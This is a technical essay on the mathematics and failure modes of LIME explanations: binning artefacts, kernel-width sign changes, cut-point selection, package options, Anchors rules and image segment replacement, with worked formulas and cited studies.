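| Value explained | KernelSHAP | LIME, 4 bins | LIME, 5 bins | LIME, 10 bins |
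|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −3.33 | 0 | −1.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.33 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.33 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 10 | 5 | 5.56 |
| 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With many bins, LIME's coefficients are close to KernelSHAP's, because each bin's average is close to the value it replaces. With only four or five bins, the error from replacing a value with its bin's average can be larger than the value itself.

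*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* tested the cancellation on a linear model with ten attributes, each with training values spread evenly over the same range. Every run used LIME to explain the same model at the same central point, with 5,000 samples per run and 100 runs per condition. LIME returned clearly non-zero coefficients with four bins per attribute, but all ten coefficients were close to zero with five bins. The formula also gives values close to zero for five bins.

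The zeros are correct in the sense that the model's average output inside the middle bin equals its average output outside it, which is the comparison LIME makes. But most people want to know whether changing the attribute changes the output, and someone who sees a coefficient of zero will conclude that the attribute is irrelevant. In this model, raising the attribute from 1 to 2 changes the output exactly as much as any other increase of 1. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* treats the effect as a defect because a change in the binning should not remove a meaningful attribute from an explanation.

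The reported $R^2$ gives some warning, but it is confusing. In the five-bin experiment the surrogate is nearly constant, so its $R^2$ is near zero. With four bins, a row whose values all lie in the two inner bins still gets an $R^2$ below 0.1. A user would probably conclude that the black box is too irregular for a linear surrogate, even though it is perfectly linear.

The surrogate's prediction for the explained row also differs from the black box's output. When the black box is linear, the surrogate's constant and coefficients add up to the black box's output at the average point of the explained box. With four bins, that point has a value of 2.5 on our attribute, while the row has a value of 1. KernelSHAP's surrogate matches the black box's output at the explained row, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

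### Sign changes at the edge of a bin

In the table's four-bin case, the coefficient changes from −3.33 to 3.33 times the weight as the feature's value moves from −1 to 1. The whole change happens at zero, where the two inner bins meet.

The same thing happens in the Adult data. Suppose a black box adds one percentage point to the probability of a high income for every year of age. With the package's default bins and sampling, the coefficient for age is about −0.08 for a 37-year-old and about +0.05 for a 38-year-old. The black box's scores for the two people differ by one percentage point, but age appears as a reason against a high income in the first explanation and a reason for it in the second.

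A change of sign is not a mistake in itself. KernelSHAP's value for age also changes sign, because being younger than average lowers the score and being older raises it, but the value passes through zero. With the training data as background, the average age is 38.6, so KernelSHAP would give the two people values of about −0.016 and −0.006, and both would see that age hardly mattered. LIME's coefficient can take only four values, one per bin, and none of them lies between −0.08 and +0.05.

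This makes the coefficient's sign hard to interpret near a cut point. For someone well inside the lowest or highest bin, the sign shows whether the prediction rises or falls with the feature, provided it moves steadily in one direction. In a middle bin, the sign depends on how the average predictions in the bins on either side balance.

### What the formula guarantees

The theorem also implies that if the black box does not use an attribute, that attribute's coefficient converges to zero, as people would want from any explainer. LIME draws the attribute independently of the rest, so samples inside and outside its bin have the same distribution over the attributes the black box does use, and the average output is the same for both groups. In one experiment in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, a model trained on wine data did not use the last six attributes, and their coefficients were zero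 apart from sampling noise.

The noise is sometimes noticeable. If the outputs vary by about 0.3 and LIME draws 5,000 samples, an attribute the model doesn't use will typically get a coefficient of around 0.01, positive or negative. A few such attributes may appear at the bottom of a list of ten.

The guarantee holds even when an unused attribute is strongly correlated with one that the model uses. If a lender's model uses income but not postcode, postcode gets a coefficient of zero, even though the two are correlated in the real population. Zero is the right answer for someone checking which attributes the model uses, but it doesn't show which neighbourhoods get low scores.

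For an additive model, whose output is a sum of separate functions of each attribute, LIME's coefficient for an attribute depends only on that attribute's function. It equals the function's average inside the explained bin minus its average outside. Take the earlier black box that uses only age and returns 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in the four bins. Someone in the third bin gets a coefficient of $0.5 - 0.35 = 0.15$ at any kernel width. This is accurate as a contrast, but it does not show that people in the top bin score higher still.

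Explanations are also linear in the model. If one black box is the sum of two others, each of its coefficients is the sum of their corresponding coefficients. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so each of its LIME coefficients is the average of the trees' corresponding coefficients.

Small changes to the black box also cannot cause large changes in an explanation. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves a bound on the whole set of coefficients, and the difference of means gives a simpler bound on each coefficient. If two versions of a model differ by at most 0.01 on every input, each of the two means changes by at most 0.01, so each coefficient changes by at most 0.02. Retraining a model to almost the same function will therefore not produce the abrupt jumps that occur at cut points.

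### When the kernel width decides the sign

The kernel width cancels out of LIME's coefficients when the black box is linear or, more generally, additive. So if changing the width changes a coefficient's sign, the black box must contain an interaction, meaning that the effect of one attribute depends on the value of another.

A small example shows how this happens. A black box uses age and income, each with four equally likely bins. It returns 0.8 for people who share both bins with the explained person, and also for people who share neither. It returns 0.2 for people who share exactly one. If the explained person's age moved to another bin and nothing else changed, the output would fall by 0.6. But three quarters of LIME's samples have an income from a different bin, and for those people being outside the age bin raises the output by 0.6. The coefficient for age averages the two effects:

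$$\beta_{\text{age}} = 0.6 \cdot \frac{1 - 3r}{1 + 3r}$$

With a kernel width of 0.5, $r$ is 0.14 and the coefficient is +0.25. The coefficient falls to zero at a width of about 0.67 and to −0.19 at 1.06, the package's default for two attributes. It approaches −0.3 for very wide kernels. In the default explanation, this person's age therefore has a negative weight, although changing only the age bin would always lower the output.

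Sign changes occur with trained models too. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* fitted a kernel regressor, a smooth non-linear model, to wine data and varied LIME's kernel width, with 1,000 samples per run and 100 repetitions. One of the four coefficients plotted in the main experiment changed sign. *BayLIME* (2020), a Bayesian version of LIME, warns that new kernel settings can easily reverse an explanation and that there is no effective way to find the best settings.

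*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* advises keeping the kernel width large and considers the default satisfactory. The coefficients do stop changing once the width is large enough. But in the example, the stable wide-kernel value of −0.3 has the wrong sign for any possible change to the explained person's age alone.

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the theory, studied a variant of LIME in which a sample's weight falls with its numerical distance from the explained row. In this variant, the width can affect the coefficients even for linear models. For the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and a width of 1, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model gives both attributes weights of the same size. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ was zero. Distance weights count near bins more than far ones, and changing the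 width shifts that balance, which can make the average outside the explained bin equal the average inside it. The package instead weights a sample by how many of its bins differ from the explained row's, so all the other bins of an attribute are reduced by the same factor. Changing the width therefore cannot cancel a linear model's coefficient in the package, although binning itself can still cause cancellation.

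### Very narrow kernels

With a wide kernel, the coefficient reflects the model's global behaviour. In the formula, narrowing the kernel corrects this. As the width shrinks, samples with several mismatches lose nearly all their influence, and the coefficient for age approaches the difference between the explained box and the boxes that differ from it only in age. In the example with age and income, this limit is +0.6, the true effect of leaving the age bin.

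*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* reports, with plots, that in actual runs, however, all coefficients go to zero as the kernel width does. The ridge penalty is the likely explanation, since the formula for a linear model does not contain the width. When nearly all the sample weights are tiny, errors on the samples add little to the total that the regression minimises. The penalty then makes up most of that total, and it is smallest when every coefficient is zero.

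*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traces this effect in images, where LIME's default width is 0.25. For a picture with 20 patches, greying out one patch cuts a sample's weight to about $10^{-7}$, and greying out half cuts it to about $10^{-70}$. Random samples rarely keep 19 or all 20 patches, so almost all of them have negligible weight. The paper also compares the 20 highest-ranked patches in real photographs across runs with different random seeds. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the overlap between two runs was about 0.4, on a scale where 1 means identical lists.

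GLIME builds the kernel into the sampling. It draws nearby samples more often and weights all samples equally, instead of drawing samples evenly and then giving distant ones less weight. With unlimited samples, both procedures lead to the same coefficients, but GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. For tabular data, the same idea would mean drawing the explained row's bin with probability $1/(pc)$ and the other bins less often. The coefficient would then be the difference between two unweighted means, at any kernel width.

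More efficient sampling makes a narrow width practical for users who want to know about nearby boxes, but it cannot determine which width to use.

### A distant bump in the same column

LIME can also report an influence where the black box is completely flat. Decision trees show how, because *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives an exact formula for them. A tree divides the input space into rectangles, called leaves, and returns one value in each. If we cut the leaves further wherever a LIME cut point crosses them, every piece $A$ lies inside a single box, and

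$$\beta_j = \frac{1}{(pc)^{d-1}}\left[\sum_{A \text{ in the same bin on } j} f(A)\,I(A)\,r^{m(A)} \;-\; \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{A \text{ in another bin on } j} f(A)\,I(A)\,r^{m(A)-1}\right]$$

Here $f(A)$ is the tree's output on the piece, $I(A)$ is the fraction of the box's samples that land in the piece, and $m(A)$ is the number of attributes on which the piece and the explained row fall in different bins. Distance enters the formula only through $m(A)$.

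Suppose a tree has two attributes, x and y, each running from −10 to 10 in four equal bins. The tree returns 1 when both attributes exceed 5, and 0 otherwise. For a point where the tree returns 1, LIME gives x a coefficient of 0.34 at the package's default kernel width. At (7, −7), the tree returns 0, and changing x alone never changes that output. Yet LIME still gives x a coefficient of 0.22, nearly two thirds as large. The coefficient is also 0.22 at (7, 3), just below the region where the tree returns 1.

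This happens because the coefficient averages over the rest of the column. Only the samples that match on the horizontal attribute include any from the top right-hand box. The vertical attribute's coefficient of −0.11 at (7, −7) is more accurate, since moving the point up into the top bin would raise the output.

The paper demonstrates the effect with a regression tree trained on a single two-dimensional bump. LIME explains the tree's predictions at one point near the bump and two distant points in line with it. At both distant points the horizontal coefficient remains high, even though the tree is flat around them. The same effect appears with Gaussian kernels. With ten bins per attribute, the explanations are close to zero over most of the plane but not in the row and column that pass through the centre of the bump.

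*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* points out that such alignments are rarer when there are many attributes. This is true of a bump that depends on all of them. With ten attributes and four bins each, a bump that fills one box adds less than 0.00001 to any coefficient, whether or not it is aligned. But a tree often isolates a region using only two or three attributes, and the unused ones then make the problem slightly worse, because the default kernel width grows with the number of attributes. If the table in our example had ten attributes and the tree used the same two, the coefficient at the bottom of the column would be 91% of its value inside the bump, up from 64%.

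The paper suggests weighting samples by their actual values as well as by whether their bins match those of the instance being explained, so that samples with distant values would count for less. Garreau and von Luxburg used similar weights in an earlier analysis, where some kernel widths could make LIME miss an attribute that a linear model used. Such weights would therefore replace one artefact with another, but they may be worthwhile for a model whose output changes sharply over short distances.

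### Where the theory stops

The theorem covers the case where LIME keeps every attribute. In the large-sample limit, selecting ten attributes from a larger table should not change their coefficients, because the match indicators are uncorrelated. With 5,000 samples, however, noise can determine which attributes LIME selects, and the theorem does not cover that selection.

The whole theory also assumes that features are sampled independently. The two means are averages over artificial people, including the female husbands that LIME generates from the Adult data, and the formula is exact for those people. So two black boxes that agree on every real person can receive different coefficients if they disagree on combinations of features that never occur. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) adds that someone can manipulate the coefficients by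 changing the distribution of the samples, without changing the black box. This is possible because, in the linear formula, the coefficient depends on the average value drawn in each bin as well as on the model's weight.

The theorem still holds for narrow kernels but loses its practical value. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* reports this problem for widths below 1 in tables with more than ten attributes, where the coefficients from a realistic number of samples may be far from their limits and the ridge penalty matters.

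The theorem also requires the explained row to lie within the range of the training data. The oldest person in the Adult data is 90. If the package explains a prediction for someone aged 95, it puts that person in the "over 48" bin and returns the usual coefficients for that bin, although none of its samples is older than 90. The black box may treat a 95-year-old quite differently, and the explanation would not show this.

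## Choosing the cut points

A LIME coefficient contrasts the bin containing the explained input with everything outside it, so the cut points determine what LIME compares. Suppose a black box takes one attribute, x, and returns 1 when x is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The values of x are spread evenly from −10 to 10. A useful explanation would have a negative coefficient at x = 1 and a positive one at x = 4.

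Quartile cuts fall at −5, 0 and 5, which puts both values in the bin from 0 to 5. Two fifths of that bin lies above 3, so its average output is 0.4. The other three bins have averages of 0, 0 and 1. If LIME draws evenly from every bin, and evenly within each bin, the wide-kernel formula gives both values the same coefficient:

$$\beta = \frac{4}{3}\,(0.4 - 0.35) = 0.4 - \frac{0+0+1}{3} \approx 0.07$$

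A single cut at 3 separates the two values and gives −1 and +1. The table shows three other choices for the same black box.

| Cut points | Coefficient at x = 1 | Coefficient at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Quartiles (−5, 0, 5) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Deciles (−8, −6, … 8) | −0.39 | 0.17 |
| One cut at 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One cut at 5 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| One cut at 3 | −1 | 1 |

With a cut at 5, the explanation for x = 4 shows a strong influence against an output of 1, although the output there is 1. Cutting at deciles gives the correct sign in both cases, but one bin still runs from 2 to 4, with the threshold in the middle. A row with x = 2.5 therefore gets the same +0.17 as a row with x = 4, although the output at x = 2.5 is 0.

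### Cuts from the data alone

Sokol and Flach call a discretisation distribution-aware if it uses only the attribute's values and class-aware if it also uses labels or predictions. The wider machine-learning literature calls the two types unsupervised and supervised, as in *Using Discretization for Extending the Set of Predictive Features* (2018).

The two common distribution-aware methods are equal-frequency cuts, such as quartiles, and equal-width cuts, which divide the attribute's range into equal intervals. They give the same cuts when the values are evenly spread, as in the example above, but can differ a lot on real data. In the Adult data, ages run from 17 to 90, so four equal-width bins would have cuts at about 35, 54 and 72, and fewer than 2% of people would fall in the oldest bin. For capital gain, the lowest of four equal-width bins would run from 0 to about $25,000 and hold more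 than 99% of people. The 39-year-old man's gain of $2,174 would then share a bin with gains of zero. Quartile cuts would instead put it in the same bin as a gain of $99,999.

Neither method uses the black box. If a company replaced its model with a different one, the quartile cuts would stay the same. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *CUTPURSE* that someone with similar data can reproduce LIME's default cut points without access to the explainer. The line "37.00 < Age <= 48.00" is therefore not evidence that the model's behaviour changes at 37 or at 48. A reader could easily think it is, because decision rules use the same notation for thresholds that do affect the prediction.

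### Cuts from labels or predictions

Class-aware methods look for cuts that leave similar outputs together on each side. A common measure is entropy, which is 0 bits when every case in a bin has the same class and 1 bit when two classes are equally common. For a cut that divides $n$ cases into groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$, the method minimises

$$\frac{n_1}{n}H_1 + \frac{n_2}{n}H_2, \qquad H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

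where $p_c$ is the share of class $c$ in a group. In the threshold example, 35% of cases have an output of 1, so the entropy before cutting is 0.93 bits. A cut at 0 brings it down to 0.44, and a cut at 3 brings it down to zero.

*Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) notes that finding the smallest adequate set of cuts is NP-hard. This means that no known method is fast in every case. In practice, programs usually choose one cut at a time, as a decision tree does.

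Whether cut points are based on labels or predictions matters when the model is wrong. If defaults in a lender's records become common above a debt of $20,000, but the model has learned a threshold of $30,000, cuts based on the labels will fall near $20,000. Someone looking for mistakes in the model needs cuts based on its predictions.

A method that considers one attribute at a time can also miss a cut that the model depends on. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two attributes is above zero, and all four combinations are equally common. For either attribute alone, half the outputs are 1 on each side of zero, so no cut lowers the entropy.

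### Cuts that people choose

Experts can set the cuts from categories their audience already uses, such as the age at which a pension starts or a clinical limit for blood pressure. These cuts are easy to explain and don't move when the data change. Like quartiles, however, they may not fall where the black box changes its output.

*BOOLXLLM* (Cheng, Kadıoğlu and Wang, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5.2, to propose thresholds for a rule learner, which builds a readable classifier from the data instead of explaining an existing one. The language model receives each attribute's name, description and units, along with the aim of the prediction, and returns thresholds meant to be meaningful in the domain. On a bank's marketing data, it changed the threshold for the length of a phone call from 393 seconds to 400, and Cheng and colleagues report no loss of predictive power. This result comes from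 a small change on one dataset.

Rounding can do more damage in LIME. Rounding the cut at 3 to 5, for example, changes the coefficient for x = 4 from +1 to −0.87. A language model given only names and descriptions can't determine where a particular black box changes its output. Its proposed cuts, like an expert's, need checking against the black box, for instance by comparing the outputs just above and below each cut.

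*Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* compared several of these methods in a system that produces counterfactual explanations, which are altered inputs that receive a different prediction. Equal-frequency cuts, entropy-based cuts and groupings from domain knowledge gave explanations of comparable quality, which suggests that the choice doesn't always matter much. LIME's coefficients could still be more sensitive to the choice, because they average over everything outside a bin, whereas a counterfactual explanation recommends a new value.

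### What the software offers

LIME's API reference lists three built-in ways to cut a numerical attribute in the Python package: "quartile" (the default), "decile" and "entropy". Users can also write a custom discretiser that returns any cut points, such as those chosen by an expert. The package has no built-in equal-width option.

The entropy option fits a decision tree to each attribute separately and uses the tree's thresholds as cut points. The code limits each tree to a depth of three, so an attribute can have up to eight bins. The user passes in labels for the trees as "training_labels", which don't have to be the true labels. Passing the black box's predicted classes instead gives cuts that describe the model, and in the threshold example this would put a single cut at 3. A user whose black box returns probabilities has to convert them to classes first.

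*Package 'lime'*, by Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, documents the R version of LIME. This version also uses four quantile bins by default, but the user can set any number of bins and can switch to bins of equal width. The documented settings include no class-aware option.

Another R package, localModel, makes new cuts for each explained case. Biecek and Staniak (2021), in *localModel*, describe its inputs as reflecting "local rather than global behaviour" of each attribute. ModelOriented's *Methodology behind localModel package* sets out the steps for a numerical attribute:

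1. Keep the explained row's other attributes fixed, vary this one, and record the black box's output. The resulting curve is a ceteris paribus profile.
2. Fit a decision tree of depth two at most to that curve, which divides the attribute into no more than four intervals.
3. Write 1 for values in the tree's interval that contains the explained value, and 0 for all others.

localModel turns a 0 or 1 back into a number by picking a value from the data that falls in the right group, so it never produces an age of 31.6 if that age isn't in the data. It handles categories differently, using the black box's predictions over the whole dataset to split them into two groups.

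| Package | Default cuts | Alternatives | Uses outputs | Cuts per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lime (Python) | quartiles | deciles, entropy, custom | with the entropy option | shared |
| lime (R) | quartiles | other numbers of bins, equal widths | no | shared |
| localModel (R) | tree on the black box's profile | none described | yes | new for numerical attributes |

Some explainability tools offer class-aware discretisation, although Sokol and Flach wrote in 2024 that, to the best of their knowledge, it was "absent in the explainability literature". The package they criticise for its quartiles has a class-aware entropy option, and localModel's cuts depend directly on the black box's predictions. Their remark is wrong about the available tools but more defensible as a comment on research and habits, because the entropy option is off by default, needs labels that the explainer otherwise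 doesn't require, and has only a one-word description in the API reference.

### One grid for everyone or new cuts for each case

Sokol and Flach argue that each explained case needs its own cuts. They compare using a shared grid to dividing one photograph into patches and applying the same outlines to unrelated photographs. Cuts that describe the model well around one person may fall in the wrong places for another.

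Experiments with decision trees suggest that even class-aware cut points can be too rigid when every case has to share them. *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5* compares two ways of handling numerical attributes in C4.5, a program that learns decision trees. One sets class-aware intervals for the whole dataset in advance, and the other lets the tree choose new thresholds in every branch. Setting the intervals in advance improved accuracy on eight tasks and reduced it on twelve, and it did more harm as datasets grew. However, these experiments measured prediction, so they are only indirect evidence about explanations.

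New cuts can also reveal behaviour that a shared grid misses. The entropy method finds no useful cut for the earlier model that returns 1 when exactly one of two attributes is above zero. But if we hold one attribute fixed and vary the other, the output jumps at zero, so localModel's tree will cut there.

Local profiles can also miss a useful cut point. Suppose a model returns 1 only when both attributes are above zero, and the explained row has −5 on both. Raising either attribute alone never changes the output, so both profiles are flat and suggest no cuts. A tree fitted to the whole dataset would cut at zero, because the output is never 1 below zero and is 1 half of the time above it. Local cuts reflect only the effect of changing one attribute of this row, and the user may want to know more than that.

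A shared grid also lets a reviewer compare applicants or count how often each age band appears, because every explanation uses the same bands. If the cuts are chosen separately for each applicant, one explanation may refer to being over 35 and another to being over 41, so their coefficients measure different contrasts. I expect most users who explain single decisions to be better off with local cuts, and most who compile explanations across many people to prefer a shared grid based on predictions.

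### Testing the purity of the bins

Sokol and Flach tested whether class-aware partitions group similar outputs better than quartiles do. Their measure is the impurity of each box, averaged over boxes with each box weighted by the number of data points in it. For classes, the impurity of a box is the Gini impurity, and for numerical outputs it is the mean squared deviation from the box's average:

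$$L_{\text{Gini}} = \sum_c p_c(1-p_c), \qquad L_{\text{MSE}} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{(x,y)\in H}(y-\bar y_H)^2$$

Here $H$ is the set of points in a box, $p_c$ is the share of class $c$ among them, and $\bar y_H$ is their average output. Lower values are better, and the value is zero when all outputs in the box are the same.

In the threshold example, the Gini impurity is 0.455 with no cuts. Quartile cuts reduce it to 0.12, because only the bin from 0 to 5 is mixed. But when LIME explains x = 4, binarisation merges the other three bins, and the impurity rises to 0.453, almost as high as with no cuts. With a single cut at 3, the impurity is zero both before and after binarisation.

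Sokol and Flach compared quartile bins with the leaves of a decision tree on four public datasets: wine and breast cancer for classification, and Boston house prices and diabetes for regression. They tested a global and a local variant of each method. The global variant made one partition from the whole dataset, while the local variant made a new one for each row, using only points no farther from it than 30% of the largest distance between any two rows.

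The trees matched the purity of the binarised quartile representation with far fewer distinct codes, especially in the local variant. They also beat the quartile boxes before binarisation, but this took more leaves, and Sokol and Flach report how many for the two regression datasets.

| Dataset | Variant | Occupied quartile boxes | Tree leaves needed to beat them |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | global | 441 | 80 |
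| House prices | local | 337 | 64 |
| Diabetes | global | 428 | 224 |
| Diabetes | local | 245 | 112 |

The house-price data have 506 rows and the diabetes data 442, so most quartile boxes held a single row. A box with one row is always pure, which makes the quartile scores before binarisation look better than they should. The trees also had an advantage, because Sokol and Flach measured purity on the same points and outputs they had used to fit the trees. A tree with 224 leaves for 442 patients has about two patients per leaf and can fit a lot of noise.

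The experiment also used the true labels in place of a black box's predictions, which Sokol and Flach say does not affect the validity of the results. This is reasonable for the general point that a partition fitted to some output will describe that output better than one that ignores it. It is less convincing for the exact numbers, since a trained model's predictions are often smoother than the labels and may need fewer leaves. With a real black box, one could also run a fairer test by fitting the cuts to some of its predictions and measuring purity on new ones.

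The experiment doesn't show that switching lime from "quartile" to "entropy" would give equally large gains. A tree can cut age at 30 in one branch and at 50 in another, while the entropy option applies every cut to the whole table and LIME then binarises the result.

### Box counts and the placement of samples

Pure bins also make an explanation harder to change by changing the samples. Sokol and Flach show how the samples enter the coefficients by solving the least-squares problem for two attributes. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of samples with the vector $(i,j)$ and $n$ the total. Then the surrogate's constant $\theta_0$ and its coefficients $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are

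$$\begin{pmatrix}\theta_0\\ \theta_1\\ \theta_2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & \frac{n_{11}+n_{10}}{n} & \frac{n_{11}+n_{01}}{n}\\[2pt] 1 & 1 & \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}}\\[2pt] 1 & \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{01}} & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}\bar y\\ \bar y_{1}\\ \bar y_{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

where $\bar y$ is the black box's average output over all samples, and $\bar y_1$ and $\bar y_2$ are its averages over the samples that match the explained row on the first and the second attribute. Each row of the matrix states one requirement: the surrogate's average must equal the black box's average over all samples, over the matches on the first attribute, and over the matches on the second.

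The cut points affect this formula only through the counts and the averages. Unlike the large-sample theorem, the formula holds for any finite set of samples and doesn't need LIME to draw the attributes independently. It leaves out the kernel, which can be included by replacing each count with the total weight of those samples and each average with a weighted average. When the two match indicators are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to the difference of means.

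Sokol and Flach compare quartile cuts with cuts that follow the classes, using their dataset of 24 points. Under the class-aware cuts, they add three points to the explained box and three to the box below it. This makes the proportions in the formula ½ and ⅓ for both sets of cuts. If the added points also make the average predictions equal, a surrogate without a constant gives identical coefficients for both sets, even though one describes the black box much better than the other.

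They also say that samples matching on neither attribute can affect only the constant, but in the surrogate that LIME fits, these samples also affect the coefficients, through $\bar y$. They would have no influence if the surrogate had no constant. If all four counts are equal, raising the output of these samples by 0.1 lowers both coefficients by 0.05.

In the threshold example, the coefficient of a mixed bin depends on how we sample, even when the black box and the cuts stay the same. We calculated the quartile coefficient of 0.07 assuming even draws within each bin. LIME's truncated Gaussian draws more values near the middle of the bin from 0 to 5, so only about 35% of them exceed 3, and the coefficient falls to 0.02. If we keep the even draws but take half of the samples outside the bin from the top bin, instead of a third, the coefficient becomes −0.10. With a single cut at 3, these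 changes in sampling have no effect because the output is constant on each side.

### Why three bins can be enough

After binarisation, a sample's entry for an attribute depends only on whether its value falls in the same bin as the explained value. For a fixed set of samples, adding or moving cuts beyond that bin's edges therefore changes neither the binary vectors nor the coefficients. An explained value needs at most two cuts, one on each side, which make three bins, and only one cut if it lies at either end of the range. Sokol and Flach conclude that more than three bins per attribute are not necessarily beneficial and that the cuts around the explained row matter most.

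This argument applies to cuts made for one row. A grid shared by all rows may need many more cuts, because different rows need different edges. In lime, adding bins usually also moves the edges of the bin that contains the explained row's value, which is how going from four bins to five could cancel the coefficients of a linear model. Adding bins can also change the samples, since the package draws values bin by bin.

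The limit of three comes from merging all the other bins into one, so a representation that merges them differently could use finer cuts. Sokol and Flach suggest letting one feature cover several bins, even bins that aren't adjacent, if people would understand the combination. They also suggest putting an outer limit on open-ended ranges such as "over 48", so that extreme values don't influence the explanation.

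### Cutting at every threshold of a tree model

For decision trees and collections of them, such as random forests, cutting each attribute at every threshold in the model loses nothing. A tree tests an attribute only against fixed thresholds, so two values between the same neighbouring thresholds give the same test results. An attribute with $n$ thresholds in the whole model is divided into $n+1$ intervals, and *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) points out that the model classifies a row and its discretised version identically.

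*On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests* (Choi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a tree that cuts X at 2 and 6 and Y at −7, which makes six boxes. The tree returns a positive decision when X is from 2 up to 6, whatever Y is, or when X is below 2 and Y is at least −7. Its decisions on the six boxes describe its behaviour completely.

LIME's second step still loses information. For a row with X = 3 and Y = 12, a sample that matches on Y but not on X could have X below 2, where the decision is positive, or X of 6 or more, where it is negative. If all the intervals are equally likely and the kernel is wide, LIME gives X a coefficient of 0.75 and Y a coefficient of 0.33, even though changing Y alone could never change the decision for this row.

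Choi and colleagues instead use the intervals to find a smallest set of conditions that guarantees the decision. One such set is "X is from 2 up to 6", and another is "X is below 6 and Y is at least −7". The condition "X is below 6" joins two of X's intervals, which a match indicator cannot express, although other Boolean variables can. Of the three Boolean encodings they examined, the one that worked has a variable for every interval and describes a range by listing the intervals it excludes.

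Finding the thresholds requires reading the model's internals, which LIME was designed to avoid. A large forest may also have far too many thresholds. If an attribute has 1,000 thresholds and the intervals are equally likely, only about five of LIME's 5,000 samples will fall in the explained interval, so its coefficient will be mostly noise. Someone who can read the thresholds would do better to keep only the few where the output changes most.

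### Anchors rules depend on the bins too

Anchors is a later method by LIME's authors that explains a prediction with a rule instead of coefficients. Sarpong and Commey say that it draws altered inputs in much the same way as LIME, and they define a rule $A$ by the condition

$$P\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid A(x') = 1\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

*MAnchors* (2025) defines a rule as a list of conditions that must all hold, each fixing one attribute to one value. For a numerical attribute, that value is a bin. A rule's precision is the probability that the black box repeats its original decision on an altered input $x'$ that satisfies the rule. This precision must be at least $1-\delta$.

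Seldon's *Anchors* documents an implementation in the Python library alibi that builds on the original code. Seldon's *alibi.utils.discretizer* shows that the library's discretiser cuts at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles by default, as LIME does. The user can choose other percentiles, but the discretiser does not take labels or predictions as input.

With quartile cuts, Anchors can't explain x = 4 in the threshold example. The rule "x is over 0, up to 5" has a precision of only 40%. If rules can use open-ended ranges, the best one for x = 4 is "x is over 0", with a precision of 70%, and the best one for x = 1 is "x is up to 5", with 87%. Neither qualifies if $\delta$ is 0.05, even though the black box follows a one-line rule. A cut at 3 gives both values a rule with a precision of 100%.

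Mixed bins can also make rules longer in tables with more attributes, because the search may add conditions on other attributes to reach the required precision. Each added condition makes the rule apply to fewer people. *Improving Anchor-based Explanations* (Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët, 2020) therefore treats the choice of discretisation as one way to improve the rules. The problem is easier to notice in Anchors than in LIME, because a precision of 40% is an obvious failure, while LIME's coefficient of 0.07 looks like an ordinary small influence.

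## Choosing segments and words for images and text

Anyone who uses LIME to explain a photograph or a sentence must make two choices, even though these inputs have no cut points. The first is the unit, which can be a segment of a picture or a word, phrase or part of a word in a text. The second is what it means for a unit to be absent. LIME can paint a segment black or fill it with its average colour, and it can delete a word or replace it with a placeholder.

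Once both are fixed, each vector of zeros and ones stands for exactly one input. Sokol and Flach point out that converting the vector back into an input only requires storing the position and pixels of each original segment, or the original order of the words. For a table, by contrast, LIME has to draw new values at random.

With tables, samples with the same Boolean vector can have different outputs, which sets a minimum on the surrogate's error. Images and text have no such minimum if the black box is deterministic, because each vector maps back to one input and so has only one output. If a linear surrogate still fits badly, the segments or words must be interacting in ways that a weighted sum can't express.

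### What replaces a hidden segment

By default, the lime package fills a hidden segment with that segment's average colour. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked out what this does to the coefficients. The package makes 1,000 altered pictures and switches each segment on or off with equal probability. With a wide kernel, the coefficient of segment $j$ approaches

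$$\beta_j = 2\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z'_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid z'_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid z'_j = 0]$$

This is again a difference between two averages, as it was for bins. For a linear black box that multiplies each pixel value $x_u$ by a weight $\lambda_u$, the coefficient at any kernel width is

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u)$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in the segment and $\bar{x}_u$ is the value that replaces pixel $u$. If the replacement looks like the original, the coefficient is close to zero, however much the model relies on that segment. Under the default there is an exact case. When the model gives every pixel in a segment the same weight, the differences from the average cancel and the coefficient is zero. A model that recognised snow by the average brightness of the background would therefore appear to ignore the background.

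Sokol and Flach measured how well different colours hide information from Inception v3, an image network published in 2016. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and cut them into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 segments with SLIC, an algorithm that clusters similar pixels. They then hid one segment, two segments and so on up to the whole picture, with 100 random patterns at each step. They tested 11 colouring strategies: six fixed colours, the segment's mean colour, and four ways of choosing colours at random. They scored each strategy by the squared difference between the network's probability for its original top class before and after hiding, so a low score means that the network could still recognise the picture.

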